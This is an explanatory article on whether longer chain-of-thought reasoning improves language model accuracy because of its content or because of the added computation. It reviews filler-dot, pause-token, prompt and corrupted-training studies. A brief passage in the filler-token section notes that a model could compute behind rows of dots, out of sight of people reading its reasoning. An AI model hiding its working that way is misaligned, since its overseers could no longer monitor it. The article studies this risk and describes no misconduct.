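# How the length of a language model's reasoning affects its accuracy

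## Reasoning tokens and the two explanations of why they help

A language model answers a question by producing text one small piece at a time. Many models answer hard questions more accurately when they write out some reasoning first, and developers have come to treat longer reasoning as a way to get better answers. Researchers disagree about whether the extra text helps because of what it contains or because of the computation the network performs while producing it. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens as the reasoning grows longer, and the evidence on that point has shifted since 2025.

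### Tokens, forward passes and chains of thought

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word, part of a longer word, a number or a punctuation mark. Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each token's position draw on the internal states (the intermediate numbers) at the positions of earlier tokens, and a further calculation then processes each position separately. Networks of this kind are called transformers, and they are the standard design for language models.

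Each run of the whole network, called a forward pass, produces one new token. The program appends that token to the text and runs the network again. Attention at each token uses only that token and earlier ones, so the internal states of earlier tokens never change. The program stores these states, and every later pass can use them.

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. The term spread with *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which obtained such text without retraining by putting a few worked examples before the question. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering, so it does not need the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts, an automatic check scores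 them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

DeepSeek-R1, an early and influential reasoning model, combined reinforcement learning with a preliminary stage in which the model imitated sample solutions. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), reports that its developers added this stage because reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced badly structured text that mixed languages. The survey also cites evidence that reasoning models use about as much of their depth per token as the models they started from, and that the gains come from longer text.

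Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Most of the studies discussed here measure it in reasoning tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a reasoning system's capabilities may change after its developer has finished building it, because its performance depends partly on test-time compute.

### How long is a chain?

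Studies measure length in steps, in tokens or by the budget the user requested, and the measures do not always agree. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) treated each sentence as a step. Their 175-billion-parameter model wrote four steps on average, and 89% of its chains of thought had between three and six. This count depends heavily on style, since a writer can put the same arithmetic into one sentence or five.

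Tokens are a better measure of computation, because the model runs a forward pass for each one. Experiments can still be hard to compare, because they count the added text differently. Lanham and colleagues used a space followed by three periods as a single token. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) counted the dots, numbers or letters they added, and a number such as "5" took up two tokens while a dot took one. "Ten dots" may therefore mean different amounts of processing in different papers.

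The requested budget is the least direct measure of reasoning length because it is a setting. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a page of developer documentation for the Claude models, describes a thinking-token budget that the user sets in advance. Anthropic has since deprecated this control and replaced it with an effort setting, which it describes as controlling how eagerly the model spends tokens. Claude 4.7 and later models reject requests that use the old control. OpenAI has a similar effort setting whose values, depending on the model, can run from "none" to "max". These effort settings influence the length of the reasoning but don't fix it. An experiment that plots accuracy against such a setting shows the effect of the request, and it shows the effect of length only if the experimenter also counted the tokens the model generated.

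### What one more token adds

You can compute 17 × 24 by splitting 24 into 20 and 4, then adding 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 to get 408. The two multiplications are parallel computation because neither depends on the other, so two people could do them at the same time. The addition is serial computation because it can't start until both products are ready. Larger problems mix the two in very different proportions. Searching a thousand pages for a name is almost entirely parallel, while a treasure hunt in which each clue gives the location of the next is entirely serial, so extra searchers do not shorten it.

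The model can attend only to the current and earlier tokens, so it cannot start work on the sum before the 24. If it must answer at once, its lower layers have to form the two products and its higher layers have to add them, all in the pass that produces the answer. A large model may well succeed on a sum this small, or the product may have appeared so often in its training data that it needs no working. The difficulty arises when a problem has more dependent steps than the layers can fit.

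If ten dots separate the question from the answer, the network runs each dot through all its layers. Because the dots come after the 24, both numbers are available at each one. The network could compute 340 at one dot and 68 at another in parallel, then use both results at the answer position.

Filler dots do not give the model a longer sequence of steps. An internal state in the fifth layer at one dot can feed only the sixth layer and above at later positions. A result computed in the top layer cannot feed any later computation, because only the dot itself returns to the bottom layer, and it is the same dot whatever the layers computed. The model therefore gains nothing by producing the dots one after another, and its internal states would be exactly the same if an experimenter typed the dots into the prompt.

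He, Fan and colleagues (2026) write in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind estimated the longest run of dependent elementary operations possible in one forward pass. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 model, their upper bound is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the text adds 20 operations. At the model's maximum text length, the bound is 11,662, only 3% above the fixed part.

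When a model writes out the steps for 17 × 24, it produces "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 =" and then the answer. The model outputs 340 as a token and reads it as input on the next pass, which can use every layer to build on it. When the model reaches the addition, both products are already in the text, so the last pass only has to add them. A written result can therefore help with serial work. It can also help with parallel work, because it adds a new position that the layers process.

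Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the chain of thought as the only way for information to get from the later layers of a transformer back to the earlier ones. *Compressed Chain of Thought* (2024), which studies extra tokens made of vectors instead of words, estimates that a network of L layers can handle a task of D dependent steps with about D/L additional tokens, if it produces them one after another. For ordinary written chains, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that the added steps extend what a transformer can compute.

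Brauer and colleagues looked for this difference in DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model. They gave it small systems of equations in which each unknown depends on the one before. For each of three conditions (no added tokens, 25 dots, written steps), they used a technique that translates an internal state into the token it most resembles, averaging over 500 examples. With no added tokens, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, with early values in lower layers and later values in higher ones. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. With written steps, each value appeared just before the place where the model wrote it down. This is what one would expect if dots spread a single pass over more positions while written steps start new passes. However, these puzzles have clean intermediate values, and the pattern may be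 harder to find in reasoning that does not divide into such clear steps.

The argument about depth also assumes the standard design. Some experimental networks pass their internal states back to the bottom layer without turning them into a word, so they can carry out a long serial computation without writing anything. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) identifies such designs as the ones that could greatly increase unwritten depth. It finds that, across openly available models, this depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as announcing that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

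### The added-computation account and the content account

Nobody disputes that every reasoning token brings more processing. The dispute is over whether it matters what the token is.

According to the added-computation explanation, reasoning tokens help because each one adds processing, whatever its text. Wei and colleagues considered this possibility in 2022, as the intuition that a chain of thought lets a model use more computation on harder problems. Lanham and colleagues later stated it as a hypothesis to test, that the gain comes from the additional test-time computation provided by longer text before the answer. In stronger versions of this explanation, added processing accounts for the whole benefit, and in weaker versions it accounts for part of it.

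On the content account, reasoning tokens help because later tokens build on what they contain. To compute 17 × 24, for example, a model can write the partial products 340 and 68, then add them. Later tokens also build on mistakes, so if the model writes 17 × 4 = 78, it will probably answer 418 instead of 408.

The two accounts differ on whether the same number of other tokens would have helped as much. Both involve computation, since someone who holds the content account can agree that the written 340 is useful because it lets the next pass compute further. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) similarly contrasts human-like decomposition of the task with the greater computation that additional tokens allow. The paper is also concerned with oversight, because people who supervise a model by reading its chain of thought rely on the model doing its work in the text, and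 they would miss useful computation done behind a row of dots.

Each account predicts the effect of two changes to a chain. The first keeps the length but removes the content, for instance by replacing every token of the written working with a dot. The second keeps the content but changes the length, for instance by writing the same 340 and 68 in a terse line of figures or in several wordy sentences.

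| Change to the chain | Added-computation account | Content account |
|---|---|---|
| Length kept, content emptied | Accuracy stays near that of the written chain | Accuracy falls back to that of an immediate answer |
| Content kept, length changed | Accuracy rises with the wordy version and falls with the terse one | Accuracy hardly moves while the needed results remain |

Both tests are harder to interpret than they look in the table. A model trained on ordinary text has seldom seen forty dots before an answer, and Lanham and colleagues suggest that this unfamiliarity may itself lower accuracy. Failure with dots could therefore mean that extra computation is useless, or only that the model never learned to use it in that form. When each step of a problem depends on the previous result, a transformer can't use dots to replace a long written chain, so the added-computation explanation can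 realistically pass the first test only on problems that divide into parallel parts.

It is hard to change the length of a reasoning chain without also changing its content. A longer chain tends to include a check, a restatement of the question or a second method, and any of these could have changed the answer. If the experimenter instead pads the chain with sentences that add nothing, the padding may distract the model, and a fall in accuracy would then reflect the kind of text added as much as the amount.

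Early experiments found that longer reasoning made models more accurate even when the extra steps seemed to add nothing new. From 2025 on, many studies found that accuracy rises with length up to a point and then falls.

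## Prompt experiments in which longer worked examples raised accuracy

Before reasoning models existed, researchers influenced the length of a chain of thought mainly through the prompt. They used few-shot prompts, which put several worked examples before the question, as Wei and colleagues had done, or zero-shot prompts, which gave no examples but added an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". Models tend to imitate the examples in a few-shot prompt, so researchers could vary the length of the reasoning by writing longer or shorter ones. Several studies from 2022 to 2024 found that longer examples led to more correct answers, and the best known of them concluded that length mattered more than whether the reasoning was right.

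### Choosing examples with more steps

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, proposed choosing the worked examples with the most steps, counting each line of a solution as a step. Their main test was GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems whose training questions come with human-written solutions. The eight examples they chose averaged 9.0 steps, compared with 3.4 in the examples Wei and colleagues wrote by hand and 2.8 in eight picked at random.

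OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, solved 48.1% of the GSM8K test problems with the handwritten examples, 49.7% with random examples and 55.4% with many-step ones. A related model trained on code, code-davinci-002, solved 61.0% with handwritten examples and 66.6% with many-step ones. The largest gain was 18 points, for code-davinci-002 on a noisier maths set called MathQA, but much of it did not come from the number of steps. The handwritten examples came from outside MathQA, and switching to random MathQA examples raised the score from 29.3% to 40.5%. The many-step examples added the remaining 6.8 points.

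Some comparisons showed no gain from longer examples. On MultiArith, a set of easier arithmetic problems, code-davinci-002 scored 95.8% with handwritten examples, 95.8% with many-step examples, and 97.3% with random ones. Two smaller models, with 6.7 and 11 billion parameters, gained almost nothing.

Prompts with nine-step examples are also longer and contain more steps in total, so Fu and colleagues tried to separate these factors on 200 questions held out from the GSM8K training data. The model scored 58.5% with eight examples of nine steps each, but 51% with twenty-four examples of three steps each, which have the same total number of steps. It also scored 51% when the researchers kept the nine steps but cut the text of each step by about half. They then chose the eight examples with the most text, which made the prompt 50% longer but with fewer steps, and the model scored 57%. They concluded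 that the number of steps per example was the main cause of the gain. On GSM8K, the evidence that steps matter more than length of text is weak, because the 1.5-point difference amounts to three questions. The gap was much wider on MathQA, where the model scored 31% with the longest examples and 42.5% with those that had the most steps.

Problems that need nine steps are harder than problems that need three, so this method changes the difficulty of the examples along with their length. Accuracy also depends on how well the examples match the question's complexity. Shum, Diao and Zhang (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*, found that nine-step examples raised accuracy on complex GSM8K questions but did poorly on simple ones. Handwritten examples of three steps or fewer did well on simple questions and poorly on complex ones, and a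 mixture of lengths beat a prompt made only of complex examples. Fu and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. Their main text reports larger gains from complex examples on problems with few steps, but the caption to the same results says simple examples did better on GSM8K problems of up to three steps. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Capabilities of Thought*, found that accuracy rose and then fell as they added steps to worked examples, a pattern they explain with a theory of reasoning limits.

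### Lengthening the same examples

To vary length without changing the problems, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, kept the questions in the examples and lengthened the solutions. They had GPT-4 rewrite the solutions to include extra steps of five kinds, and they counted each kind as one added step:

- Think about the word: a definition of the key terms in the question, for instance that Tokyo is the capital of Japan.
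- Read the question again: a restatement of what the question asks for.
- Repeat the state: a short summary of where things stand, such as "coin is now tail up" after someone flips a coin.
- Self-verification: a check on the answer before giving it, for instance that joining the last letters of four words must produce four letters.
- Make an equation: the problem in symbols, sometimes with an unknown x.

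They applied these steps to the handwritten examples and to examples from Auto-CoT, a method that picks a varied set of questions and has the model write the solutions. A zero-shot prompt has no examples to lengthen, so they extended the instruction to "Let's think step by step, you must think more steps".

The main results are averages over three runs of GPT-3.5-turbo-1106, an OpenAI model from late 2023. Five of the eight datasets contain maths word problems (MultiArith, GSM8K, AQuA, SingleEq and SVAMP). StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several pieces of common knowledge. In Letter, the model joins the last letters of several names, and in Coin, it tracks a coin that some people flip and others don't. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the change.

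| Dataset | Zero-shot, with "you must think more steps" | Handwritten examples, lengthened | Auto-CoT examples, lengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 91.5 → 95.2 | 93.5 → 97 | 94 → 97.2 |
| GSM8K | 64.1 → 76.1 | 64.7 → 70.1 | 65.8 → 78.8 |
| AQuA | 55.6 → 62.11 | 55 → 62.5 | 65 → 64.03 |
| SingleEq | 87.43 → 87.43 | 92.1 → 88.97 | 92 → 92.71 |
| SVAMP | 79.99 → 79.99 | 82.3 → 85.2 | 81.9 → 83.7 |
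| StrategyQA | 58.34 → 72.6 | 65.3 → 68.86 | 65.3 → 70.26 |
| Letter | 69 → 69 | 75 → 77.8 | 73.5 → 71.2 |
| Coin | 93 → 97 | 92.7 → 97.3 | 93 → 99 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 24 comparisons, stayed the same in three and fell in three. The size of the gain varied widely, with GSM8K accounting for about half of the total improvement from longer Auto-CoT examples. SingleEq, whose problems each reduce to one equation, hardly gained from any of the changes and lost about three points with longer handwritten examples. This fits the paper's conclusion that simple tasks need fewer steps.

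The gains in this study are less certain than they look. For each dataset, Jin and colleagues report the score at the number of added steps that worked best, and they describe no separate set of questions for choosing that number. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even when the extra steps do nothing. The zero-shot figures for SingleEq and SVAMP also match the baseline to two decimal places, although the reported spread between runs differs. Separate sets of runs would rarely produce such a match, and Jin and colleagues do not explain it.

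Small changes to a prompt can also move scores by several points. Shum and colleagues shuffled the order of the handwritten GSM8K examples ten times, and the worst order scored 3.3 points below the published average. That figure is only a rough guide because they used an older model, but half of the sixteen changes in accuracy that Jin and colleagues got by lengthening examples were smaller than 3.3 points. Their gains on GSM8K were larger, at 5.4 and 13 points.

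Jin and colleagues describe accuracy as rising roughly linearly with the number of added steps, up to six. That range is too short to show what would happen at twenty or fifty. In a comparison of three models on GSM8K, the weakest, text-davinci-002, gained most from the longer examples. GPT-4 was the most tolerant of them, with no fall in accuracy, which suggests that accuracy did fall at some point for at least one of the weaker models.

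They also ran the experiment in reverse, having GPT-4 merge two randomly chosen neighbouring sentences of a worked solution into something shorter without losing information. Accuracy dropped to about the level of "the zero-shot method". The size of that drop depends on which zero-shot method they meant. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 30.4% with no examples and no instruction to reason, and 64.1% when told to think step by step. Compared with the Auto-CoT prompt's score, a fall to the first level would be more than 33 points, and a fall to the second would be less than two.

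### Does length matter more than correctness?

The paper's best-known claim is that a long chain with mistakes in it can work as well as a correct one. Jin and colleagues changed one step in each example to a wrong one and kept the rest. The errors made little difference on arithmetic problems, but on logical tasks such as Coin, one wrong step often broke the whole chain. They nevertheless conclude that a chain's length matters more than its factual accuracy.

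The error in the paper's arithmetic example is mild. Joan has 10 books and Tom has 38. The altered solution contains the line "books = 10 + 8 = 48", but the next line, "They have 10 + 38 = 48 books together", gives the correct sum and answer, so the slip is corrected within the example. The altered Letter example is more damaging because it ends in "mel" instead of the correct "mell", and the altered StrategyQA example concludes that you can take a taxi across the sea from Tokyo to New York.

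Even a serious arithmetic error in an example need not harm the answer, because the test question has different numbers. The example shows the model what kind of working to write, and the model then does its own calculations. The paper similarly suggests that the model learns the pattern of the chain more than the individual calculation. A wrong step in an example is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a wrong step in the model's own chain, which later tokens would build on. Experiments that train models on corrupted chains come closer to testing whether the content of the reasoning matters.

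In a less famous but more informative test from the same paper, Jin and colleagues changed the numbers in the example questions so that the solutions no longer fitted them. One question has 66 pictures with 89 of them in one album, which is impossible, and its solution uses different numbers. With lengthened Auto-CoT examples, the change lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 78.8% to 75.2%, still far above the 65.8% for the original short examples. Accuracy fell in all eight comparisons of this kind, by between 0.4 and 3.6 points. So the model got most of the benefit from the form of the examples, and correct details added a little more.

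### What the extra steps contained

Jin and colleagues say that they added no new information, which is true in that the extra steps contain few facts the model lacked. But the steps can still add a lot of content. When a model works through a series of coin flips, "coin is now tail up" is the intermediate result that the next step needs. An equation turns a story into something the model can solve by fixed rules, and a check can catch a wrong answer before the model gives it as the final answer. If content rather than length raises accuracy, these kinds of text should help. Rereading the question is the closest of the five kinds of step to pure length, but even that puts the relevant words next to where the model uses them. Jin and colleagues do not report how much each kind of step contributed, so we cannot tell from their results whether restating the question helped as much as writing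 an equation.

GPT-4 wrote the longer solutions, whereas the ordinary Auto-CoT examples came from the model's own zero-shot reasoning. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models in the study, and its rewriting may have made the solutions clearer as well as longer.

The more basic difficulty is that these experiments varied the length of the examples, while the added-computation account concerns the tokens the model processes after it has seen the question. The examples come before the question, so the model cannot work on the question while processing them. Longer examples can give the model more computation on the problem only by leading it to write a longer chain of reasoning.

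Fu and colleagues found that code-davinci-002 wrote chains with more steps after many-step examples, on both GSM8K and MathQA. Jin and colleagues report that the models' replies followed the patterns in the examples, but they don't report how many tokens the models wrote. In both studies, the replies probably changed in both length and content. For example, a reply that includes equations because the examples did is also longer, and the accuracy figures cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

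The zero-shot instruction acts somewhat more directly on the model's own reasoning, since the model has no examples to copy and can only respond by writing differently. Even so, the experimenter controls only the length requested, and the model may write a different length. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), which has a similar design, gives each model the same questions with instructions to reason in three steps or fewer, in about seven, in roughly fifteen, or with no limit. It leaves the unlimited condition out of its ordered comparison because the number of steps the models wrote there did not line up with the number they wrote under the fifteen-step instruction.

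### Shorter chains at almost the same accuracy

In *C3oT*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that wrote much shorter reasoning would get fewer answers right, as would be expected if length itself raised accuracy. They used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. GPT-4 first compressed the worked solutions in four datasets while keeping the key information. For example, it shortened "Natalia sold 48+24=72 clips altogether in April and May" to "She sold 72 clips in April and May". The researchers then trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the long solutions only, the short solutions only, or both. In the mixed training, an instruction before each question asked for either detailed or brief reasoning, and at test time the model received the instruction to be brief.

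On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.4% after training on long solutions and 31.0% after training on short ones, so training on shorter reasoning lowered accuracy, as Jin and colleagues had found with prompts. But the model trained on both scored 36.9% while writing chains 57% shorter than those of the long-trained model. The model trained only on short solutions wrote chains of nearly the same length, 59% shorter, so the length of the generated chains cannot explain the six-point gap between these two models. More likely, the long solutions were better training material, and the model could use what it had learned from them without writing out every step.

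The pattern was similar elsewhere. The model with mixed training scored about a point or less below the long-trained model on the two maths sets, and beat it on the two sets of common-knowledge questions, by 5.4 points in one case. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that showing each question with two solutions works as data augmentation (extra training material made from existing data), which may account for part of those gains. They also trained a model to reason in its internal states without writing any steps, and it scored only 11.2% on GSM8K. So models could do without half of the text on these problems but still needed some written working. This fits fairly well with the prediction that accuracy hardly changes while the needed results remain in the chain.

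Together with the prompt studies, C3oT suggests that long examples and long chains have separate effects. A model can learn how to solve a problem from long examples, in a prompt or in training data. Its own chain has to include only the steps it needs to reach the answer, which may take fewer words than the examples used.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment on newer models?

No published study seems to have repeated the five-step design on models released in 2025 or 2026. *Curie* (2025), which presents a system of AI agents that run experiments, draws some of its benchmark tasks from Jin and colleagues. It grades the agents partly by whether their conclusions match the published results, so a good score does not independently confirm those results.

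Later work suggests that many-step examples help less as models improve. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing examples, including the rule of Fu and colleagues, on open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, most of them released in 2024. With eight examples, accuracy on GSM8K and the harder MATH set was usually no better than with a zero-shot prompt. Where examples chosen for their many steps did better, the gain was about 0.2 points. Older or weaker models such as Llama 2 7B still gained clearly. Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which are far longer than ordinary examples, did not reliably help the Qwen models. Replacing half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to the largest Qwen model, and Cheng and colleagues infer that strong models mostly ignore the examples and follow the instruction.

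They also found that some of the apparent benefit of examples in GSM8K tests came from a marking error. Common evaluation programs took the last number in a reply as the answer, and without examples the models tended to put their answer in a box that these programs misread. Jin and colleagues instead took the first part of the reply that fitted the answer format. It is hard to say whether this rule favoured the longer prompts, but answer extraction is another way that changing the examples can alter the score without altering the reasoning.

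The closest recent test is in Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a base model, meaning one not yet trained to follow instructions. Yandex varied the length of the reasoning in the prompt's worked examples and measured several base models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Longer examples generally raised scores, though the effect varied by model. The test did not separate the effect of length from that of content. On harder problems, Yandex found that examples could keep the model's reasoning too short, so it removed them and left the length up to the model.

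Worked examples appear to have a different effect on reasoning models. In tests on two difficult datasets, *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found that reasoning models tended to write fewer steps with worked examples than without them. Accuracy rose with the average number of steps in a reply and fell with the number of tokens. The paper attributes this to replies in which the model rechecks itself many times within a single step, so a chain with few steps can still contain many tokens.

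## Training models on meaningless or corrupted reasoning

Prompts that change the length of a chain of thought tend to change its content too. Training gives researchers more control because they choose the text between the question and answer in every training example. They can use blank tokens, reasoning full of errors, or reasoning for a different problem, then test the trained model on new questions. Good results show that a network can learn to benefit from that kind of text, but not that a model trained on ordinary text uses its own chain of thought in the same way.

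### Pause tokens

Lanham and colleagues found that adding periods before the answer only at test time did not help. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, suspected this was because the model had never learned to use the extra positions. They added a "pause" token to the vocabulary and used it during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. They inserted pauses at random places, up to 10% of each sequence, and did not train the model to predict them. In fine-tuning they put 10 or 50 pauses between each question and its answer, and they normally used the same number at test time.

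With pauses in both stages, a one-billion-parameter model beat an ordinary model of the same size on eight of nine tasks. The largest gain, 18 points, came on SQuAD, where the model finds the answer to a question in a given passage. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%.

The results were much weaker when the pauses appeared only in fine-tuning. Accuracy rose on about five tasks, mostly by less, and fell on GSM8K. This version is the relevant one for existing models, which were pretrained without pauses. Goyal and colleagues guess that ordinary pretraining biases a model towards quick computation. They also tried pauses in pretraining alone, which clearly helped on only two tasks. So on most tasks the benefit came from the extra positions at answering time, not from a general improvement to the network during pretraining.

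More pauses did not always help. On GSM8K, ten worked best, and fifty brought accuracy back down to that of the ordinary model. On SQuAD, more than ten were needed. The main results use the better of the two settings for each task, which somewhat favours the pauses.

A small model of 130 million parameters gained from pauses on only six tasks. Goyal and colleagues suggest that pauses let a network apply more of its parameters to the question, which would help a small network less because it has fewer different computations to apply. They prove a simplified version of this claim. If a task contains more independent computations than the input has tokens, a two-layer transformer with enough parameters can perform it only with pauses. Like filler dots, pauses help only with parallel computation.

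### A task that dots can solve

Pfau and colleagues built a task on which blank tokens should help. In 3SUM, the model receives a list of items, each a short row of digits, and decides whether any three add up to zero. The model adds each column separately and keeps only the last digit of the total, so 7 + 2 + 1 counts as 0.

In the list A = 05, B = 75, C = 22, D = 13, the first digits of B, C and D add up to 10, and so do their second digits. Both sums count as 0, so the answer is "True". This list has only four groups of three to try, but a list of twelve items has 220. A shorter method is to add the items in pairs and look for the third item that would bring each sum to 00.

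| Pair | Sum | Item needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70 | 30 | No |
| A and C | 27 | 83 | No |
| A and D | 18 | 92 | No |
| B and C | 97 | 13 | Yes, D |
| B and D | 88 | 22 | Yes, C |
| C and D | 35 | 75 | Yes, B |

No row uses the result of another, so a network can work on all the rows in parallel, with one dot for each. In one layer, each dot attends to two items and adds them. In the next layer, it searches the list for the missing item. The answer position then checks whether any dot found one. A longer list needs more dots (twelve items make 66 pairs) but not more layers.

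Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters from scratch on ten million such problems. With six items, it learned the task with or without dots. With twelve items, it scored 100% with dots and 66% without, which they describe as near random. The version without dots had trained for five times as long. To test whether the network used the dots, they froze a trained network and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. That fits the method of adding pairs, because there were about twice as many dots as pairs.

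Replacing the reasoning with filler did not lower accuracy on this task, as the added-computation account predicts. It lowered accuracy slightly on a second task, in which the model counted pairs that add up to zero, but every digit in the input was shifted by an amount that the model saw only at the end. The model scored 95.1% with written working, 93.6% with filler that repeated the question, and 78.7% with neither.

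Whether the dots helped depended on the training data, however. Half of the 3SUM examples contained dots, and the other half contained the pair sums written out. A network trained only on examples with dots stayed at about 71% accuracy on lists of fourteen items, no better than with an immediate answer. The steps in the written half also had to be parallel. In one variant, the written examples added up the second column of a group only if the first column came to zero, so later steps depended on earlier ones. In eight of nine runs with this data, the network did not learn to use the dots, and in the ninth it hardly needed them.

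People usually write out solutions in dependent steps like these, so ordinary text gives a model little help in learning to compute while it outputs dots. *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) uses 3SUM as a proxy for more complex reasoning, but 3SUM represents only the parts that split up as neatly as the table. The problem must also be large relative to the network for filler to help. With eight items, dots helped only when each item had at least six digits, and Pfau and colleagues expect integer addition to be too simple for large models to gain anything from filler.

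### Wrong digits and shuffled steps

Replacing a chain of reasoning with dots removes all its content. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead kept the text but damaged it in specific ways. They collected 4,618 correct solutions to maths problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model, on these solutions. Its average score over four maths tests rose from 56.7% to 66.3%. They then repeated the training with damaged data. The percentages in the table's middle column are the shares of digits, phrases or steps affected.

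| Training data | Amount of damage and average accuracy (%) | Accuracy with the most damage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with wrong final answers | n/a | 63.1 |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 20%: 62.3; 50%: 65.9 | 63.0 |
| Digits replaced at random | 20%: 64.5; 50%: 64.2; 70%: 62.0 | 2.7 |
| Steps shuffled | 33%: 62.3; 67%: 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 33%: 62.3; 67%: 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 33%: 63.7; 67%: 52.0 | 44.5 |

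Li and colleagues conclude that the content of a chain's individual steps hardly matters compared with its structure, by which they mean the logical connection between each step and the ones before it. This is close to the content account, in which reasoning is useful because later tokens build on earlier ones. Their subtitle, in which they write that content is not what matters, is therefore easy to misread as support for the added-computation account.

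The shuffled chains are better evidence against that account. Models trained on them wrote longer replies than the model trained on intact chains, so they used at least as much computation, but with full shuffling they were no more accurate than before fine-tuning. Over 92% of their replies opened with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. However, the model already wrote short chains before fine-tuning, averaging 684 tokens on MATH-500, so the experiment doesn't compare shuffled chains with immediate answers. Training on incoherent text may also have harmed the model in ways that hid a benefit from the extra tokens.

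Wrong content had larger effects than the "minimal" ones Li and colleagues describe. Training on intact chains raised scores by 9.6 points. Wrong final answers removed a third of that gain, and replacing 70% of the digits removed almost half. But differences of three or four points may be due to chance. One of the four tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a single problem shifts the average by 0.8 points. Removing a fifth of the "wait" phrases also appeared to lower scores more than removing half of them, which makes little sense unless the scores are noisy.

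The drop from 62.0% to 2.7% makes sense given what a model can learn from random digits. When 70% of the digits are random, about 37% are still right, because a random digit matches the original one time in ten. Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time, so a model that always writes the most likely digit will still write the right one. When all the digits are random, no digit is more likely than another, and the model learns to write numbers unrelated to the problem, apparently including those in the final answers. A model trained on mostly wrong arithmetic may therefore have written mostly correct arithmetic when tested, so the good scores at 70% do not show that a chain full of errors works as well as a correct one.

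Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on short solutions. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 84.8% to 70.4%, whereas training on long chains raised it to 89.2%. The short solutions came from a different dataset, so length was not the only difference between the two training sets.

### Search records from the wrong maze

It is hard to say exactly when a reasoning step written in natural language is wrong. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training models on mazes of 30 by 30 cells. The reasoning in the training data was a record of A* search, a standard method that always explores next the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. The record lists each cell when the search reaches it and again when the search has finished with it, along with both distances, so a program can check every line.

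They trained three versions of a transformer with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. The training data for the first version contained only the maze and the path. The second version's data also had the correct search record before the path, and the third's had the search record from a different maze before the correct path. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had ordinary pretraining, on 50,000 mazes with the search record written in English sentences. The table gives the percentage of mazes for which each model found a valid path. All the training mazes were of one type, without loops.

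| Training text | From scratch: same type | From scratch: long corridors | From scratch: caves with loops | Qwen3-8B: same type | Qwen3-8B: long corridors | Qwen3-8B: caves with loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct record and path | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Wrong maze's record and path | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

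Models trained from scratch did about as well with records of the wrong maze as with correct ones. None of the records these models wrote was valid for the maze in question, and many ran through walls. Wrong records had a larger advantage when the training mazes were themselves caves with loops, and in that setting the advantage held up with different starting weights. Reinforcement learning then raised the score of the model trained on wrong records from 83.3% to 99.5%, and the score of the model trained on correct records from 79.9% to 89.6%.

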